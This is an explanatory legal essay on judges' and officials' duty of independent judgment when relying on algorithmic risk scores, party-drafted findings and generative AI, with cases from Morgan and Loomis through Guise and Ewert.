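# The Duty of Independent Judgment and the Rubber-Stamping of Algorithmic Recommendations

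## What independent judgment and rubber-stamping mean

Judges, doctors, lawyers, engineers and many public officials owe a duty of independent judgment. When the law or a profession gives one of them a decision to make, that person must base it on their own assessment of the case, and must be able and willing to depart from the advice they receive. The duty is much older than computers, but it has become harder to define now that so much of the advice comes from software. Some American courts give judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some hospitals use software to mark suspected tumours on scans. A person still signs off on the decision, but people disagree about what that person must do before signing, and about whether a professional who routinely adopts the machine's recommendation has breached the duty.

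Suppose a judge at a bail hearing has to decide whether to jail a man until his trial for burglary. The file includes a report from a risk assessment tool, which uses statistics from the records of similar people to score how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. The report rates his risk at eight out of ten and recommends detention, and the judge orders it.

Nobody can tell from the order how she reached her decision. She may have read the file, noticed that he had missed two earlier court dates, and treated the score as one more reason for an order she was already inclined to make. This is reliance, which means giving the recommendation weight, whether or not it deserves any. She may instead have read the file, thought he ought to go home, and detained him anyway because she trusts the tool more than herself. This is deference, which means letting the recommendation settle the matter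 in place of one's own view of the case. Or she may have had forty hearings that morning and signed without opening the file or ever asking whether the tool's scores are any good for defendants like this one. This is rubber-stamping, which means adopting a recommendation as one's own decision without assessing either the case or the grounds for relying on the recommendation. If she had released him, her decision would have been an override, which is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

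A judge who agrees with the tool may still be judging independently, because a good tool and a careful judge ought to agree most of the time. Overrides don't prove independence, since a judge who releases everyone with a persuasive lawyer overrides the tool often and may assess nobody. Another judge might skip the file but have studied the tool's track record closely and have good grounds for trusting it. Under the definitions here, she defers without rubber-stamping, but the rival views of the duty disagree about whether she has fulfilled it.

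### Authority, assessment and reasons

The duty may require up to three things of the bail judge. Arguments about it often go wrong because one person is thinking of authority and another is thinking of reasons.

A decision-maker has authority when the decision is hers to make and no other person, machine or fixed rule makes it for her. Having this authority on paper may not be enough. National Magazine's *Keeping humans in the loop* describes a hypothetical judge who has to explain, after a public outcry over a sentence, why she did not follow the machine. The article reports on a 2019 talk in Montreal by Pim Haselager, a philosopher at Radboud University. He warned that human supervision as a mere "stamp of approval" muddles accountability and can undermine professional pride. He proposed that organisations settle what right their people have to refuse a recommendation before bringing such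 tools into legal decisions.

Assessment means that she takes in the evidence about this defendant and weighs it. Someone with full authority can still fail to do this through haste or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

Having reasons means she can explain her decision in terms that bear on the man in front of her. "The tool gave him an eight" explains how the order came about, but whether it also counts as a reason for the order is disputed.

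A person can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. Jurors have authority and must weigh the evidence, but in most common-law trials they give no reasons. A law clerk may read every page and write excellent reasons without having any authority. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in State v. Loomis (2016), when it let sentencing judges consider a risk score but forbade them to make it the determinative factor, meaning the one that settles the decision by itself. By then, courts had been dealing with the equivalent problem with human advisers for most of a century.

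### Dictation and fettered discretion

At common law, an official who holds a discretion must exercise it personally. An official who lets somebody else decide is acting under dictation, and one who applies a rigid rule and refuses to consider the individual case is fettering the discretion. Roncarelli v. Duplessis, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1959, was a clear case of dictation. The premier of Quebec told the head of the province's liquor commission to cancel a Montreal restaurateur's licence because the man kept posting bail for Jehovah's Witnesses, and the court ordered the premier to pay damages.

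Lavender v Minister of Housing (1970) is subtler and closer to the problem of the risk score. After a public inquiry, the Minister of Housing and Local Government refused a company permission to dig sand and gravel on good English farmland. His letter explained that his policy was not to release such land for mineral working if the Minister of Agriculture objected, as he had in this case. The High Court quashed the refusal. The Minister of Housing was free to have a policy and to give the objection great weight, but he had treated it as a veto, so the Minister of Agriculture had in effect made a decision that Parliament had given to the Minister of Housing.

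The refusal in Lavender was unlawful because the minister with authority to decide had in effect let another minister decide, not because anyone had been careless. An inspector had heard the evidence, the decision letter openly stated the reason for the refusal, and the refusal may well have been right on the merits.

English courts still allow officials to follow a policy closely. In British Oxygen v Board of Trade, also decided in 1970, the House of Lords upheld a refusal to subsidise gas cylinders under a policy of paying nothing towards items that cost less than £25 each. Lord Reid accepted that a policy might be as precise as a rule, provided the officials would still listen to anyone with something new to say. If a risk score takes the place of the Minister of Agriculture, a judge could usually detain high scorers as long as the judge will hear why a particular one is different. The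 judge could not treat a high score as a bar to release. The comparison is imperfect, since a tool is neither another official nor a policy the judge made.

### The Morgan cases: who has to look at the evidence

The fullest American treatment of the duty to assess a case arose from a dispute over livestock fees. The Secretary of Agriculture had capped what agents could charge for selling animals at the Kansas City Stock Yards, under a statute that let him do so only after a "full hearing". The agents brought fifty suits, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence and knew about the matter only from talks with his own staff. An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument but had not made the decision.

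In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the official who makes the findings must consider and appraise the evidence that supports them. It rejected a reading of the statute that gave the power to the department as a whole, which would have let one official consider the evidence and another make the findings. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," but the official need not hear the evidence in person. An examiner may take it, competent subordinates may sift and analyse it, and lawyers may argue in writing, so long as the official then considers it before deciding. Hughes reasoned that courts treat an official's findings as conclusive, and that they can do so only by assuming the official has worked from the evidence to the conclusion in good conscience.

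The justices did not yet know whether the Secretary had done any of this, so they sent the case back to let the agents try to prove their allegation. The order included the phrase "careful consideration of the entire record", but Hughes held that this could not settle the question, because an official could then escape the statute merely by claiming to have complied with it.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary who had signed the order, testified about how he had reached his decision. The record held about 10,000 pages of oral testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits, all taken by the examiner before Wallace came into office. Wallace dipped into it from time to time to get a general sense of it. He took the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument home and read them. He then discussed the proposed findings with officials of the Bureau of Animal Industry, the branch of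 his department that had run the case against the agents and drafted the 180 findings. He changed a few rates and signed. Asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he answered that it represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau's men.

That is an unusually honest description of what many people do with a recommendation. They react to a conclusion that somebody else drew from evidence they have only sampled. When the case returned in 1938, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether this amounts to assessment. The justices assumed that Wallace had understood the evidence well enough, and agreed with the government that a court should not probe his mental processes. They struck the order down because Wallace had adopted the prosecuting side's findings after private discussion with its officials, and the agents had had no chance to see those findings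 or answer them.

The dispute reached the Supreme Court for a fourth time in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). By then the Secretary had reopened the proceedings, served the old findings on the agents as a starting point, let them bring new evidence, and set rates at the same level. The agents had again put him on the witness stand and questioned him at length about how he had studied the record. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that questioning a judge that way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that an official who does similar work deserves similar protection. The Court upheld the Secretary's order.

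Justice Owen Roberts dissented. He observed that, with one immaterial exception, every finding on cost had come through the new proceedings unchanged, "even to the fourth decimal place", and he did not believe that anyone had weighed the changes in the market since 1933. The majority pointed to the Secretary's written findings, which discussed those changes, and concluded that he had considered them but did not find them persuasive. Both sides were inferring the Secretary's thinking from documents, since they could not examine it directly.

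After Morgan, the duty was strict, but a breach was very hard to prove. In Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), the court allowed challengers to question officials who had made formal findings at the time of the decision, but only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. An official who signs unread papers and claims to have considered them carefully is fairly safe from challenge, unless the failure is evident on the face of the record.

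### Judges who copy

Written findings ought to show how a judge got from the evidence to the result, but in American courts the winning side often drafts them. *Unoriginal Sin* (2025), an article on judicial plagiarism, describes both requesting and adopting these drafts as widespread, and notes that the practice helps busy courts dispose of cases.

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants to run the city's recreation programme. The city hired a 24-year-old man, and she sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum explaining why she had won. He asked her lawyer to draft fuller findings based on it, obtained the city's detailed objections, and then issued his own findings, which differed considerably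 from the draft. The appeal court thought findings produced this way called for especially close scrutiny, and it reversed his decision.

The Supreme Court restored Anderson's victory. It acknowledged that it had criticised verbatim adoption before, especially where the findings were bare conclusions without references to the record, and that lawyers who know they have won are apt to overreach. But it held that even findings a judge adopts word for word "are those of the court", and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous, the same test as for any other findings. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on the practice, reproduces the passage at length. The holding went further than the facts needed, since this judge had already made up his mind, supplied the framework and heard the other side.

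Lower courts have set limits on such copying. In Andre v. Bendix (1985), another of the rulings in LLRX, a trial judge had copied about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including spelling mistakes. The winner pointed to some 94 edits, which satisfied the appeal judges that the trial judge had at least read the brief. They still ruled for Bendix because the resulting findings were inadequate. The same appeal court had earlier thrown out an injunction where the judge had not read the findings entered in the court's name. In Bright v. Westmoreland County (2004), a different appeal court refused to extend Anderson from findings to a whole judicial opinion, which the trial judge had taken almost verbatim from one side. The appeal judges held that an opinion is the litigants' proof that the judge "actively wrestled with their claims", which a copied opinion does not provide.

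A Canadian case was more extreme. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth, and after a 30-day trial Justice Joel Groves found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors negligent and awarded $4 million. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment were copied nearly word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions, without attribution, and that 40 were in his own words. Two of the three judges in the British Columbia Court of Appeal held that copying on this scale was itself strong evidence that he had not examined the case independently and impartially.

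The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013). It presumes that judges have done their job, and a party challenging a judgment must rebut that presumption. According to Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013), a court may set the judgment aside if the copying would lead a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, to conclude that the judge did not put her mind to the facts, the arguments and the issues and decide them impartially and independently. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that copying does not have that effect "without more", as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?*, and the evidence did not show that Groves had failed to apply his mind. The court therefore accepted that he had judged independently, but it reviewed his conclusions on their merits and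 left only one of the five defendants liable.

These rulings apply only partly to algorithms. The judges were concerned largely about partisanship, because a lawyer writes a draft to win. A risk tool has no client, so adopting its output seems less objectionable in that respect. But a score of eight out of ten comes without the reasons found in a lawyer's draft, which the judge can check against the record and the losing party can attack, as Bessemer City did at length.

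### Lawyers, engineers and pharmacists

Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the template for most states' rules, requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". Independence here mainly means freedom from pressure. A companion rule bars lawyers from letting anyone who pays or recommends them direct their judgment. Lawyers may freely use other people's research, as long as the advice they give clients is their own.

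An American engineer may generally seal only plans prepared under his or her "responsible charge", which the licensing boards' model law describes as direct control and personal supervision of the work. Missouri enforced this rule after two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people. A steel fabricator's drawings had changed how the hanging rods carried the upper walkway, and the engineers' firm had approved the drawings. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily design such connections. In 1988 a state appeal court upheld the loss of their licences, reasoning that an engineer cannot delegate the responsibility that goes with the seal.

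A pharmacist has a lighter duty. Under the federal regulation on controlled drugs, the prescriber bears the main responsibility for a proper prescription, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". The pharmacist need not examine the patient or repeat the diagnosis, but she may not fill a prescription that she knows has no legitimate medical purpose, or ignore signs of one, such as a string of customers with identical opioid orders from one distant clinic. She relies on doctors' conclusions, and uses her own judgment to decide whether she can rely on each prescription.

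## Sentencing by risk score: State v. Loomis and the cases after it

The best-known ruling on how much weight a judge may give an algorithm concerns COMPAS, a proprietary risk assessment tool from a company then called Northpointe. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it in 2012 to help staff decide how to supervise and treat offenders, and judges soon began receiving its scores at sentencing. In 2015 the state's court of appeals asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court whether judges could rely on the scores without violating a defendant's right to due process, and the court answered in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

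### The sentence

Eric Loomis briefly fled from police at the wheel of a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin, after a drive-by shooting in February 2013. Prosecutors believed he had also been driving during the shooting, which he denied, and they charged him with five offences. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious ones, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but agreed that the judge could consider them at sentencing. The two remaining charges carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

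Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, which corrections staff write to help a judge choose a sentence. It came with a COMPAS printout showing three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report explained that the scores compare an offender with people who have similar records and do not predict what that offender will do. It recommended using them to choose whom to treat and what to work on during supervision, but warned against using them to set the severity of a sentence or to decide whether to send someone to prison.

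The prosecutor cited the high scores anyway as factors in determining the sentence, and so did Horne. He told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then said, "I'm ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime". In the same sentence he also cited Loomis's history, his history on supervision, and the risk assessment tools, which suggested that he was extremely likely to reoffend. The sentence came to six years of confinement and five of supervision after release, according to *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015), which Loomis's lawyer filed with the Supreme Court.

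Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was designed to help corrections departments allocate resources, much as an insurer uses tables of accident rates to set premiums. Even if 95% of defendants who go to trial are convicted, he said, it would be wrong to skip a particular defendant's trial on the grounds that he is 95% likely to be guilty. Thompson also pointed out that a judge knows little about the score and does not know which state's offenders the tool compares the defendant with.

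Horne refused the request. He said he had used the score only to corroborate the other factors, and that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS in the report. At an earlier hearing, though, he had said that judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with COMPAS. The presentence report warned against that use, so Horne seems to have been following his training.

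### What the court allowed and forbade

Loomis made three due process arguments. The first was that he could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court, answered that he could check the information used to produce it. The printout listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could dispute any of them or argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. Neither he nor the judge could see how the tool weighed the answers.

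He also objected that the tool took gender into account. The parties could not agree on how it did so, again because of the secrecy. The court accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, held that allowing for this made the scores more accurate, and found no proof that Horne had relied on gender.

Loomis's third argument, that a score built from group data deprived him of an individual sentence, comes closest to the duty of independent judgment. The court agreed that using the score as the determinative factor would raise a due process problem. It noted that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The Department of Corrections expects its own staff to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the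 tool cannot account for, and encourages them to override it when they do. The court expected judges to use the same kind of discretion.

That 10% is a rare official estimate of how often a competent person ought to depart from a recommendation. It is a forecast about corrections staff, so it is not a quota for judges. Someone could also override one score in ten and pick the wrong ones. But the estimate implies that a person who never disagrees over hundreds of cases is probably missing some that warrant an override.

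The court then set out its rule. A sentencing judge may treat a COMPAS score as a relevant factor in matters such as:

- diverting low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison to an alternative;
- assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community;
- setting the terms and conditions of probation and supervision, and the responses to violations.

A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. When the judge considers whether community supervision would be safe and effective, the score may not be the determinative factor. The judge must explain the factors, other than the score, that independently support the sentence.

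Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must list these limits in writing and give the judge five cautions:

1. Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to prevent disclosure of how the tool weighs factors or determines scores.
2. Because the scores rest on group data, they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk.
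4. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study checking it against Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
5. COMPAS was developed for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected this list to change. For instance, if somebody completed a Wisconsin study, the fourth caution would have to be removed or updated with the results.

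The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison him. Yet a judge who concludes that he cannot be supervised safely has usually decided to imprison him. The two rules are consistent only if "determine" means to decide on the score alone, so that a judge may count the score in favour of prison as long as other factors also support it. The court seems to have wanted a stricter rule on severity. It called the tool a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because a risk score has nothing to do with how much punishment someone deserves.

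The court applied the rule to Loomis and found that Horne had known the main limits of COMPAS, since the presentence report stated them, and had given the score "little or no weight". Horne had discussed the gravity of the offence, Loomis's character and the need to protect the public. At oral argument, Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not be challenging the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The court upheld the sentence, and in 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

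### Two concurrences

No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack was troubled that the majority used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. The court of appeals had asked about relying on COMPAS, so readers might take the majority's answer as permission to rely on it. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS along with many other factors, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

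In her concurrence in *State v. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required any judge who considers a risk tool to evaluate on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the sentence. She acknowledged that trial courts are short of time, but saw this evaluation as part of Wisconsin judges' existing duty to explain how they exercise their discretion.

She also acknowledged that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how COMPAS works and had got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had turned it down without giving a reason. Abrahamson thought this was a mistake, because "the court needed all the help it could get." A trial judge with a printout is unlikely to learn how the tool works if the state's highest court could not find out after full argument.

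Abrahamson's proposal and the majority's rule protect against different failures. A judge who has never considered whether COMPAS works well can comply with the majority's rule by listing the other factors that support the sentence, but would not satisfy Abrahamson's proposal. Under either opinion, a judge could not let the tool determine the sentence, even if she had studied it closely and found it more reliable than her own judgment.

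### Considering without relying

Roggensack plainly allows a judge to give a score some weight, and in ordinary speech that means relying on it to that extent. If a score could never make any difference, there would be no point in showing it to a judge. She seems to rule out only deference to the score.

Her wording is awkward because Wisconsin law already had a test of reliance. In State v. Travis (2013), a judge had passed sentence mistakenly believing that a mandatory minimum applied. The test, as Rosenberg quotes it, was whether the judge had given the wrong information "explicit attention" or "specific consideration", so that it formed part of the basis for the sentence. Horne had named the COMPAS score among his reasons for ruling out probation. He therefore relied on it under that test, and the court of appeals had said that he did. A judge who openly considers a score and gives it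 any weight will nearly always have relied on it under Travis.

Travis also held that a judge's later denial of reliance is not conclusive. Rosenberg argued that Horne's statement that he would have passed the same sentence anyway deserved no more trust than the denial in Travis. The best answer is that the mandatory minimum in Travis did not exist and so should have played no part, whereas Loomis held that a COMPAS score is legitimate information that a judge may weigh. Horne therefore needed to show only that the score had not been determinative, and the transcript gave his statement some support.

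The line is workable as an instruction to a conscientious judge. It resembles the one the High Court drew in Lavender between giving an objection great weight and treating it as a veto. A judge can check whether she is treating a high score as decisive by asking herself whether anything about this defendant could lead her to grant probation despite it.

The duty to exercise independent judgment is much harder for an appeal court to enforce than the duty to give independent reasons. Suppose the seriousness of the offence and Loomis's record would have led to four years of confinement without a score, and the high score raised this to six. Nothing suggests that Horne reasoned this way, but if he had, he could still have truthfully listed the same factors. They would support six years as well as four, since the law allowed more than seventeen. Independent reasons show that a judge could lawfully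 have reached the sentence without the score, but not that the judge would have.

The problem is worse in close cases. If everything else leaves a judge evenly divided between probation and prison, a high score will send the defendant to prison. The score is still not the determinative factor as the court seems to use the term, because it decided the outcome only after the other factors had left the judge undecided. A rule against this would in effect forbid judges to consider the score at all, which is what Loomis had asked for.

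Horne said the score corroborated his other reasons, but it was not independent of them. Thompson testified that the bars for general and violent risk depend only on a person's age at first offence, current age and criminal history. Horne had already weighed Loomis's history and his record on supervision. The score may have added something, since it reflects how often people with such records went on to reoffend, which no judge can learn from a single file. But because the weights were secret, Horne could not tell how much of the score was new information. A judge who sees the same facts in the file and again in a score may become more certain without having learned much.

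An appeals court could detect improper reliance on a risk score if the judge gave no other reason for the sentence or said that the score had determined it. A judge who has read Loomis is unlikely to do either. When a judge cites the score only as support for other reasons, a single transcript will almost never show that the score changed the sentence. If the judge later says the sentence would have been the same without the score, that claim is no easier to disprove.

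### Warnings and weight

Christopher Slobogin, who directed the criminal justice programme at Vanderbilt Law School, praised the ruling to the news organisation ProPublica as one of the most sophisticated judicial treatments of risk tools so far. But he doubted that judges could follow it. He said that, all else being equal, a defendant with a high score will be much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison, whatever the court says about determinative factors.

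A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review argued that the written cautions would not make judges properly sceptical, because a judge learns from them that critics exist but not how strong the criticisms are. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions about race cannot tell whether to discount a score slightly or disregard it, and most judges have no training that would help. The comment added that judges face pressure to use the tools, because institutions promote them and a number that looks objective is appealing. Horne's remark about his training fits that account.

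The majority could reply to Slobogin that it let judges weigh risk scores, so it never promised that the scores would have no effect. That reply seems right for the choice between prison and supervision. It is less convincing for the severity of a sentence, because the court accepted that risk scores should play no part in setting severity but left no practical way to detect when they had.

The Harvard comment's objection applies to the cautions, which were only one of the safeguards. Judges have a duty to give independent reasons whether or not the warnings change anyone's mind, and a defence lawyer can use the warnings to argue that the judge should give a score less weight. Researchers have since run an experiment on whether the Loomis cautions change what people do with a score. Abrahamson's proposal would have met the objection more directly, because a judge who has to explain on the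 record why a tool's weaknesses do or do not matter in the case cannot simply skip over them.

### Malenchik and Samsa

Much of the Loomis rule came from an Indiana case. Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had assessed him with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire that an officer fills in about an offender's record, work, family, friends and attitudes. His score of 41 put him in the high-risk category, and another test indicated a probable drug or alcohol dependence. The trial judge mentioned both results twice before sentencing him to six years, with two suspended.

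In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, Justice Dickson (2010) wrote for a unanimous state supreme court that judges may use such scores to supplement other evidence. A score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and judges may not use it to set the overall length of a sentence. They may use it to decide how an offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it and what treatment to order. The LSI-R's manual says its designers never meant the tool to help establish "the just penalty".

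Dickson's reason for the limit is that many LSI-R questions ask for the officer's opinion, such as how much an offender's attitudes need to improve. The judge hears the evidence at sentencing and may form a different one. A judge who counted the total as an aggravating circumstance would be adopting the officer's view of matters that the judge has a duty to assess.

Within those limits, the court endorsed scores more strongly than Wisconsin's later would, saying that judges should consider them where possible. It also disapproved of Rhodes v. State (2008), in which Indiana's court of appeals had said that relying on a scoring model to determine a sentence was an abuse of discretion and undercut the judge's duty to tailor the sentence. The court upheld Malenchik's sentence because the trial judge had cited many other reasons for it, including Malenchik's earlier probation violations and his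 habit of blaming circumstances.

The transcript in that case shows how hard it can be to tell what part a score has played. Because the court reporter had left out some punctuation, Dickson acknowledged in a footnote that the judge's remarks could be read in two ways. He might have said that the risk of reoffending was "quite high according to" the tests, which would make the scores evidence of danger. He might equally have said that the risk was quite high, and then that, according to the tests, there were things they needed to do, which would make the scores a guide to treatment. The court was roughly distinguishing between these two uses.

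Under *Malenchik*, an LSI-R score could not be a mitigating circumstance either. Dickson (2010) applied that rule the same day in a companion case, *J.S. v. State*, in which a man convicted of child molesting wanted his fairly low score counted in mitigation. Indiana's appeal courts were still citing *J.S.* in April 2023, according to the case's page on vLex, a legal database.

Before Loomis, Wisconsin's court of appeals reviewed a maximum sentence imposed despite a low risk score. Jordan Samsa had pleaded no contest to the third-degree sexual assault of a fourteen-year-old girl. COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending as low, and the presentence report recommended five years' probation with one year in jail. Judge David Miron looked at a different part of the printout, which scored Samsa's needs for treatment and support. He said these were "off the charts" and called Samsa a poor risk. The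 prosecutor had asked for four years of confinement and four of supervision, but Miron imposed five of each.

Samsa argued that the COMPAS needs scales show where an offender could use help and do not measure danger. The court of appeals rejected this argument. In *State of Wisconsin v. Jordan John Samsa*, Presiding Judge Hoover (2014) called it "untenable" to suggest that a judge's discretion must yield to COMPAS. He wrote that COMPAS was only one tool, and that a judge could rely on some parts of the assessment and reject others.

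Miron certainly exercised authority, and he gave reasons. One was that the presentence report recommended a specialised test for sex offenders, which nobody had used. His other reason is weaker. From experience, he treated high needs as a sign of high risk, although the tool's designers had built a separate risk scale and the defendant had scored low on it. The court considered whether he was entitled to disagree with COMPAS but hardly considered whether he had read it correctly. Under this decision and Loomis, a Wisconsin judge may reject a score but may not let one determine the sentence, and an appeal court will not look closely at either choice.

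### Iowa: objections that came too late

In an Iowa burglary case, a risk score came closer to deciding the sentence than in Loomis. Montez Guise broke down the door of his former girlfriend's apartment, violating a no-contact order. Under his plea agreement, the prosecutor recommended a suspended ten-year sentence with probation, but the presentence report recommended prison. It contained one sentence about a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which had indicated that Guise should be supervised "at an intensive level".

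Judge Colleen Weiland told Guise that he was a danger to society and could not be rehabilitated in the community. She cited his criminal record, his earlier probation and parole revocations, and a new charge he had received while awaiting sentence. She then cited the tool, saying that his risk level meant he needed intensive supervision, and "for that reason, I'm not accepting the plea agreement." She sentenced him to up to ten years in prison.

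"That reason" could mean the tool's result, which she had just mentioned, or everything she had said up to then. If she meant only the result, the score was close to determinative. Even if she meant everything, she treated advice about how intensively to supervise a man as a reason to lock him up, although intensive supervision could equally have meant strict probation.

Iowa's court of appeals vacated the sentence because no statute authorised the tool's use in sentencing and nothing in the record explained what the tool measured or how it was scored. The ruling did not rest on the score having been determinative. The state supreme court reversed. Justice Wiggins (2018) wrote in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* that Guise had never raised the issue of statutory authority and had raised due process too late. At sentencing, Guise had corrected one detail in the report and told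 the judge she could rely on the rest. The sentence stood, although he could still bring a separate claim that his lawyer had failed him.

The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* reports that the court disposed of due process challenges in two other cases, Gordon and Buesing, in the same way on the same day. In State v. Headley (2019), the court again refused to hear a late due process claim. It also found no abuse of discretion where a judge had considered risk assessments in a presentence report that the defendant had not challenged.

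Requiring defendants to object in time is ordinary, but the requirement is hard to meet here. Justice Brent Appel agreed with the result in Guise and wrote separately about the difficulty. Defendants usually see the presentence report only a few days before sentencing. A serious challenge to a tool's reliability requires an expert, and a defendant without money needs the court's permission to hire one. Guise's lawyer had only a single sentence in the report to work with. Appel thought the argument for fuller information was "certainly not frivolous", and wrote that Iowa law does not allow bare conclusions in court without statistical context.

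He did not want to ban the tools, though. He warned that sentencing by gut feeling can reflect the judge more than the defendant, and that a former prosecutor's gut feeling may differ from a former public defender's. He thought a well-made tool might counter this and prompt judges to think harder.

Appeal courts upheld the sentences in Malenchik, Samsa, Loomis and Guise. In each case the sentencing judge had given a reason other than the risk score, and the appeal court either found that reason sufficient or did not decide the question.

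### Who checks the tool

Legislatures have given judges different instructions. Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider the results of a defendant's risk and needs assessment, so a judge there who ignores a score is at fault. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission has an instrument that came into use in 2020. When it identifies an offender as unusually high or low risk, it prompts the judge to get a fuller report on that person before passing sentence. Considering such evidence about the individual is part of the judge's duty, and a judge given only a score can easily skip it.

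In Ewert v. Canada (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada placed the duty to check a tool on the institution that uses it. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people and that nobody knew whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible.

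A majority of the court held that the service had breached this requirement because it had known of the concern since 2000 and kept using the tools without finding out whether the concern was justified. The judges did not find that the tools were biased, and they rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The ruling rests on one statute and concerns decisions inside prisons, so it gives little guidance on what a sentencing judge must do. But it dealt with a problem that the Loomis cautions leave to each trial judge, who is told that a tool may be inaccurate for minority offenders and must decide how much to discount a particular defendant's score. The prison service had the data and eighteen years to investigate, whereas no judge could do that research before a sentencing hearing.

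## Rules for judges who use generative AI

A COMPAS printout gave Judge Horne three scores, and he had to find his own reasons for sending Loomis to prison. The Loomis requirement of independent reasons depends on the judge having to supply them. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request, can supply the reasons too. A judge can upload both sides' briefs and receive a draft ruling that sets out the facts, cites cases, answers the losing side's arguments and names a winner. If she signs it, she has met a duty to give reasons even though she has not worked through the case herself.

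When a judge copies a party's draft, the losing side can compare the ruling with its opponent's brief, but it has no such document to check when the judge copies an AI's draft, and it may not know that AI wrote it.

A ready-made draft also removes a check on the judge's own thinking. A judge who has picked a winner on instinct may find, when she tries to write down why, that the explanation doesn't work, and change her mind. If AI gives her only a score, she still has to write her reasons, but a draft lets her skip that step. This fits the view of Sundaresh Menon, the Chief Justice of Singapore. According to the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he told Australian judges that the case for AI is strongest where it gathers information, more qualified where it analyses material or proposes outcomes, and most limited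 where it formulates a judge's reasons.

### What judges may and may not do

In England and Wales, the latest edition of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) allows judges to use AI to summarise long documents, plan presentations and deal with emails and meetings. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, and against using it for legal research except as a reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct.

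Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT in roughly that way for part of a judgment in 2023. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), he said that he took full personal responsibility for the text, that the program had done a task he was about to do himself, and that he already knew the answer.

Under the same guidance, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, and they "must always read the underlying documents", because AI cannot replace a judge's direct engagement with the evidence. This is stricter than the 1936 Morgan decision, which let competent subordinates sift and analyse the evidence for the official who decided. The guidance therefore lets a judge use an AI summary to navigate a long file or refresh her memory of it, but not to avoid reading it.

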